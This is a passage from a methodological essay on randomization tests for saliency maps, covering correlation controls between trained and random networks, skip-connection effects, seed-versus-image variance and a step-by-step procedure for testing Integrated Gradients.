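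A simple model shows how to read the two scores together. Suppose each random network's map consists of a common pattern, which comes from the image and the architecture, and an unrelated part that comes from the weights. If the common pattern accounts for a fraction $b$ of the variance in a random network's map, and a fraction $a$ in the trained network's map, the Pearson correlations are

$$\rho_{\text{random–random}}=b,\qquad \rho_{\text{trained–random}}=\sqrt{ab}.$$

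Dividing the square of the trained–random score by the random–random score therefore gives $a$.

| Trained–random | Random–random | Common pattern in the trained map ($a$) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | The map ignores the weights |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | The trained map has as much of the common pattern as a random one |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% | Training has replaced most of the common pattern |
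| 0.6 | 0.4 | 90% | Training has strengthened the common pattern |

The last row would look like a failure in most published tests. But a network trained on a task where outlines matter may well respond to outlines more consistently than a random network does, and an accurate map should show this.

The random–random score shows how much the weights can change the map, so it has to be well below the upper reference. Comparing the trained–random score with it then shows whether the trained map resembles the random ones more or less than they resemble each other. On signed maps, random–random correlations usually average zero by the symmetry argument, so the experimenter has to look at their spread or average their absolute values.

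Comparisons with the input need the same preprocessing as comparisons between maps. In the linear model with a black baseline and normally distributed random weights, the signed IG map has an average correlation of 0 with the photograph. If brightness typically varies by 50% around its mean, the absolute map has a correlation of 0.51 with the photograph. The absolute maps of two random networks have a correlation of 0.51 squared, or 0.26. A higher correlation between the two maps would mean that they share something other than brightness, such as outlines.

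### The controls in GNN-VIEW

Lucatelli and colleagues ran a randomization test with most of these controls. They randomized all the weights of their weather network at once, using five random seeds, and made four comparisons:

- the trained network's map with each random network's map;
- the random networks' maps with each other;
- the trained network's map with the input;
- the random networks' maps with the input.

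Each comparison used Pearson correlation for the signed maps and Kendall correlation for the ranking of the 166 input fields. A field is one weather variable at one time. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The test covered two forecasts for Hurricane Laura, 50 forecasts chosen at random, and 50 that had very large errors, with at most ten from any family of variables.

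The analysis of the two sets of 50 used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, paired by forecast. This test checks whether the differences between two comparisons for each forecast lean consistently in one direction. The results were also corrected for the number of tests.

The trained–random correlation was lower than the random–random correlation for both the maps and the rankings. Results on the larger sets of forecasts agreed with the hurricane results, and gradient × input did about as well as IG. A low trained–random score alone could have meant that IG maps from any two networks are unrelated, but the higher random–random correlation rules this out.

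The rankings also partly followed the size of the input values. To test whether this was a defect, the researchers removed one field at a time and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes followed the IG ranking more closely than they followed input size. A ranking can therefore partly follow input size and still describe the network correctly.

The random–random score may instead come from the network's skip connection, which copies the previous value of the target variable straight to the output and isn't affected by randomizing the weights. Every map may therefore contain the same strong saliency score at the target location, and one strong score can dominate a Pearson correlation. This could explain why the random networks' signed maps resemble each other at all. The researchers left the previous target value out of their deletion tests, but they don't mention leaving it out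 of the randomization test. Comparing the maps with and without it would show whether it explains the resemblance.

### When only the top layers are random

When only some layers are randomized, the similarity score should not be compared with the score for two completely random networks, because some trained layers remain. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 network's trained layers up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five seeds. The LRP maps still marked a face and hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick as important, and a lake and some grass as unimportant. The lake and grass were already unimportant in the researchers' map of total activation at layer 12, which does not depend on any class, so no random layers above it could have made an accurate map highlight them.

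Skip connections preserve even more. If the researchers' approximation of the upper layers as linear holds, the output splits into two parts,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the randomized weights. An attribution method that adds up in the same way gives a map for $A$, which changes, plus a map for $B$, which doesn't. If the $B$ map accounts for 80% of the variance and the $A$ maps before and after are unrelated, the two complete maps have a correlation of 0.8.

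This is roughly what happened in the ResNet-34 experiment described earlier, where the map stayed largely the same and the logits before and after randomization were correlated. Splitting the LRP map showed that the part that passed through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the part that passed through the random weights changed strongly but was weaker. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network, which had hardly changed.

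By this argument, a saliency map that changes quickly under randomization is not always better. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a method called CGI and shows an example in which its map goes almost blank as soon as the final layer of a VGG-19 is randomized, while the gradient × input map still shows the bird. The paper presents the blank map as a success, but every layer that detects parts of the bird was still intact. The blank map may correctly reflect the random class score while giving no information about the features in those earlier layers.

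Binder and colleagues suggest comparing the maps only at pixels to which the trained lower layers respond, or removing the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that both methods are hard to define in general and may depend on the architecture. A simpler control is to put two different sets of random upper layers on the same trained lower layers and compare the resulting maps. Their similarity shows how much the image and the lower layers contribute. Experimenters should also report the correlation between the logits before and after randomization, which shows how much the network's output has changed.

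### Pixels, images and seeds

For two unrelated maps of $n$ independent pixels, the standard deviation of the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.003 for 299 × 299 pixels. A GradCAM map for Inception v3 can be enlarged to that size, but it comes from an 8 × 8 grid and so contains only 64 separate numbers. The standard deviation is then about 0.13, and higher if neighbouring grid cells are correlated. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero, although treating every pixel as independent would put it at 30.

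*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* builds its maps from 8 × 8 masks and tests them on one pair of images. The nine layers discussed earlier come from a table of 16, where the top-down correlations range from −0.27 to 0.28. The authors call these low. With about 64 independent cells, the extremes are roughly two standard deviations from zero. Thirteen of the 16 values are negative, but each stage also includes the layers randomized in previous stages, so these are not 13 independent results. Shuffling only one layer at a time gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.92, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' statement that all versions of the test gave low correlations.

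Images and random seeds are the right units for statistical inference. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, between images with $\sigma_i$, and for each combination with a further $\sigma_e$, the average over $K$ seeds and $N$ images has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{KN}.$$

Suppose all three standard deviations are 0.1. With one seed and 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.10. An experimenter who looked only at the spread between images would calculate 0.0045, which is far too small. Using 20 seeds and 50 images takes the same 1,000 comparisons but gives a standard error of 0.027.

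*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) averages its randomization test over 1,000 ImageNet images and reports 95% confidence intervals that seem narrow, but it does not report variation between random networks. Its method attributes a prediction to wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes, instead of pixels. The version based on IG changed less under randomization than the version based on SmoothGrad. The researchers attribute this to a general bias toward coarse patterns in networks, including random ones. Comparing two random networks would test this explanation directly because, if it is correct, the IG version should also give similar maps for both.

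The GNN-VIEW test has 50 forecasts in each large set, but they all use the same five random networks. The results therefore generalize better to other forecasts than to other random weights. Five seeds are too few for a test across seeds, because a two-sided Wilcoxon test with five pairs can't give a $p$-value below 0.0625, even if all five differences have the same sign.

### A yes-or-no test or a ranking

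Binder and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no test, partly because noise lowers the similarity score and partly because no one has defined the right amount of change. In a linear model with a black baseline, gradient × input gives the exact contribution of each pixel. Yet the absolute values of its maps for two random networks are still correlated, unlike those of the plain gradient, because both maps are multiplied by the same photograph. Ranking the methods by how much their maps change would put the gradient first, although each method correctly measures a different thing.

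Many researchers nevertheless rank methods by their scores. Angelakis calls IG the most sensitive method in his comparison, and Hedström and colleagues designed their new versions of the test partly to make rankings more reliable. A practical argument for ranking is that every method's explanations changed to some degree in Hedström and colleagues' experiments, so a pass-or-fail test that required only some change would pass all the methods and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

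With a deterministic method, even a tiny difference between two maps is a real effect of the weights, and with enough images even a small average difference will be statistically significant. For a yes-or-no test, the experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand how far below the upper reference the score must fall for a method to pass. The experimenter can then compare the methods that pass using other tests, such as deletion.

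Rankings are also easy to manipulate. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows this for faithfulness tests, which remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure the effect on the network. On MNIST, replacing the pixels with uniform noise gave LRP the worst of three scores, while blurring them gave it the best. Both replacements are common in the literature, so someone who wants a particular method to rank first can search the accepted settings for the one that favours it most.

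To counter such manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across a range of settings instead of one. They manipulated a different kind of test, but randomization tests allow at least as much freedom in choosing settings. Even two options each for sign handling, colour channels, normalization, similarity measure, order of randomization and distribution of the new weights give 64 versions.

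### A procedure, applied to Integrated Gradients

The following steps use IG on an image classifier with a black baseline as an example.

1. **State what the map is for.** A developer may want to know which pixels raised the logit and which lowered it. Someone who sees an absolute heat map only learns where the large scores are. These uses need separate tests.

2. **Choose the sign handling and the measure to match.** For the developer, keep the signs and use Spearman correlation, along with the share of pixels whose sign stays the same. For the heat map, take absolute values and use Spearman correlation for the ranking, or top-$k$ overlap if people only look at the brightest areas. To find out whether viewers would see the same shapes, add HOG similarity or SSIM.

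3. **Fix the settings in advance.** These include the class, the baseline, the number of integration steps, the rule for merging colour channels, the normalization, the distribution of the random weights and the margin for a pass. If several settings are equally reasonable, run them all.

4. **Exclude pixels that are zero by construction.** For IG, these are the pixels where the image equals the baseline. Choose them from the image and not from the map, because a zero elsewhere may be a genuine result. If the test concerns what viewers see, report the full picture as well.

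5. **Run the controls.** With 20 fully random networks, each image gives 20 trained–random scores and 190 random–random scores. Compare both kinds of map with the input too. For an upper reference, double the number of integration steps in the trained and random networks, and retrain the network a few times if this is affordable.

6. **Report distributions.** Show the spread over seeds and images separately. For signed maps, give the average absolute correlation as well as the average correlation, so that a map that keeps switching between the photograph and its negative can't pass.

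7. **Report disagreements between measures.** *Disentangling Visual Transformers* does this by publishing a rank correlation curve and a Pearson curve for the same randomized networks. If signed Spearman correlation falls to its reference and HOG similarity stays well above zero, both results belong in the report, each with the use of the map that it concerns.

The published results for IG cover only some of these steps. For the developer's use, the average signed correlation falls to zero on MNIST and ImageNet, but this is weak evidence without the spread over random networks. For the heat map, Sundararajan and Taly used random vectors to show that the image alone can account for the absolute correlation of about 0.4 on the non-zero pixels of MNIST digits, although comparing two random networks would be a better control. The Spearman and HOG scores for IG in *Playing the network backward*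 should be judged against the similarity between the IG maps of two random networks for the same photographs.
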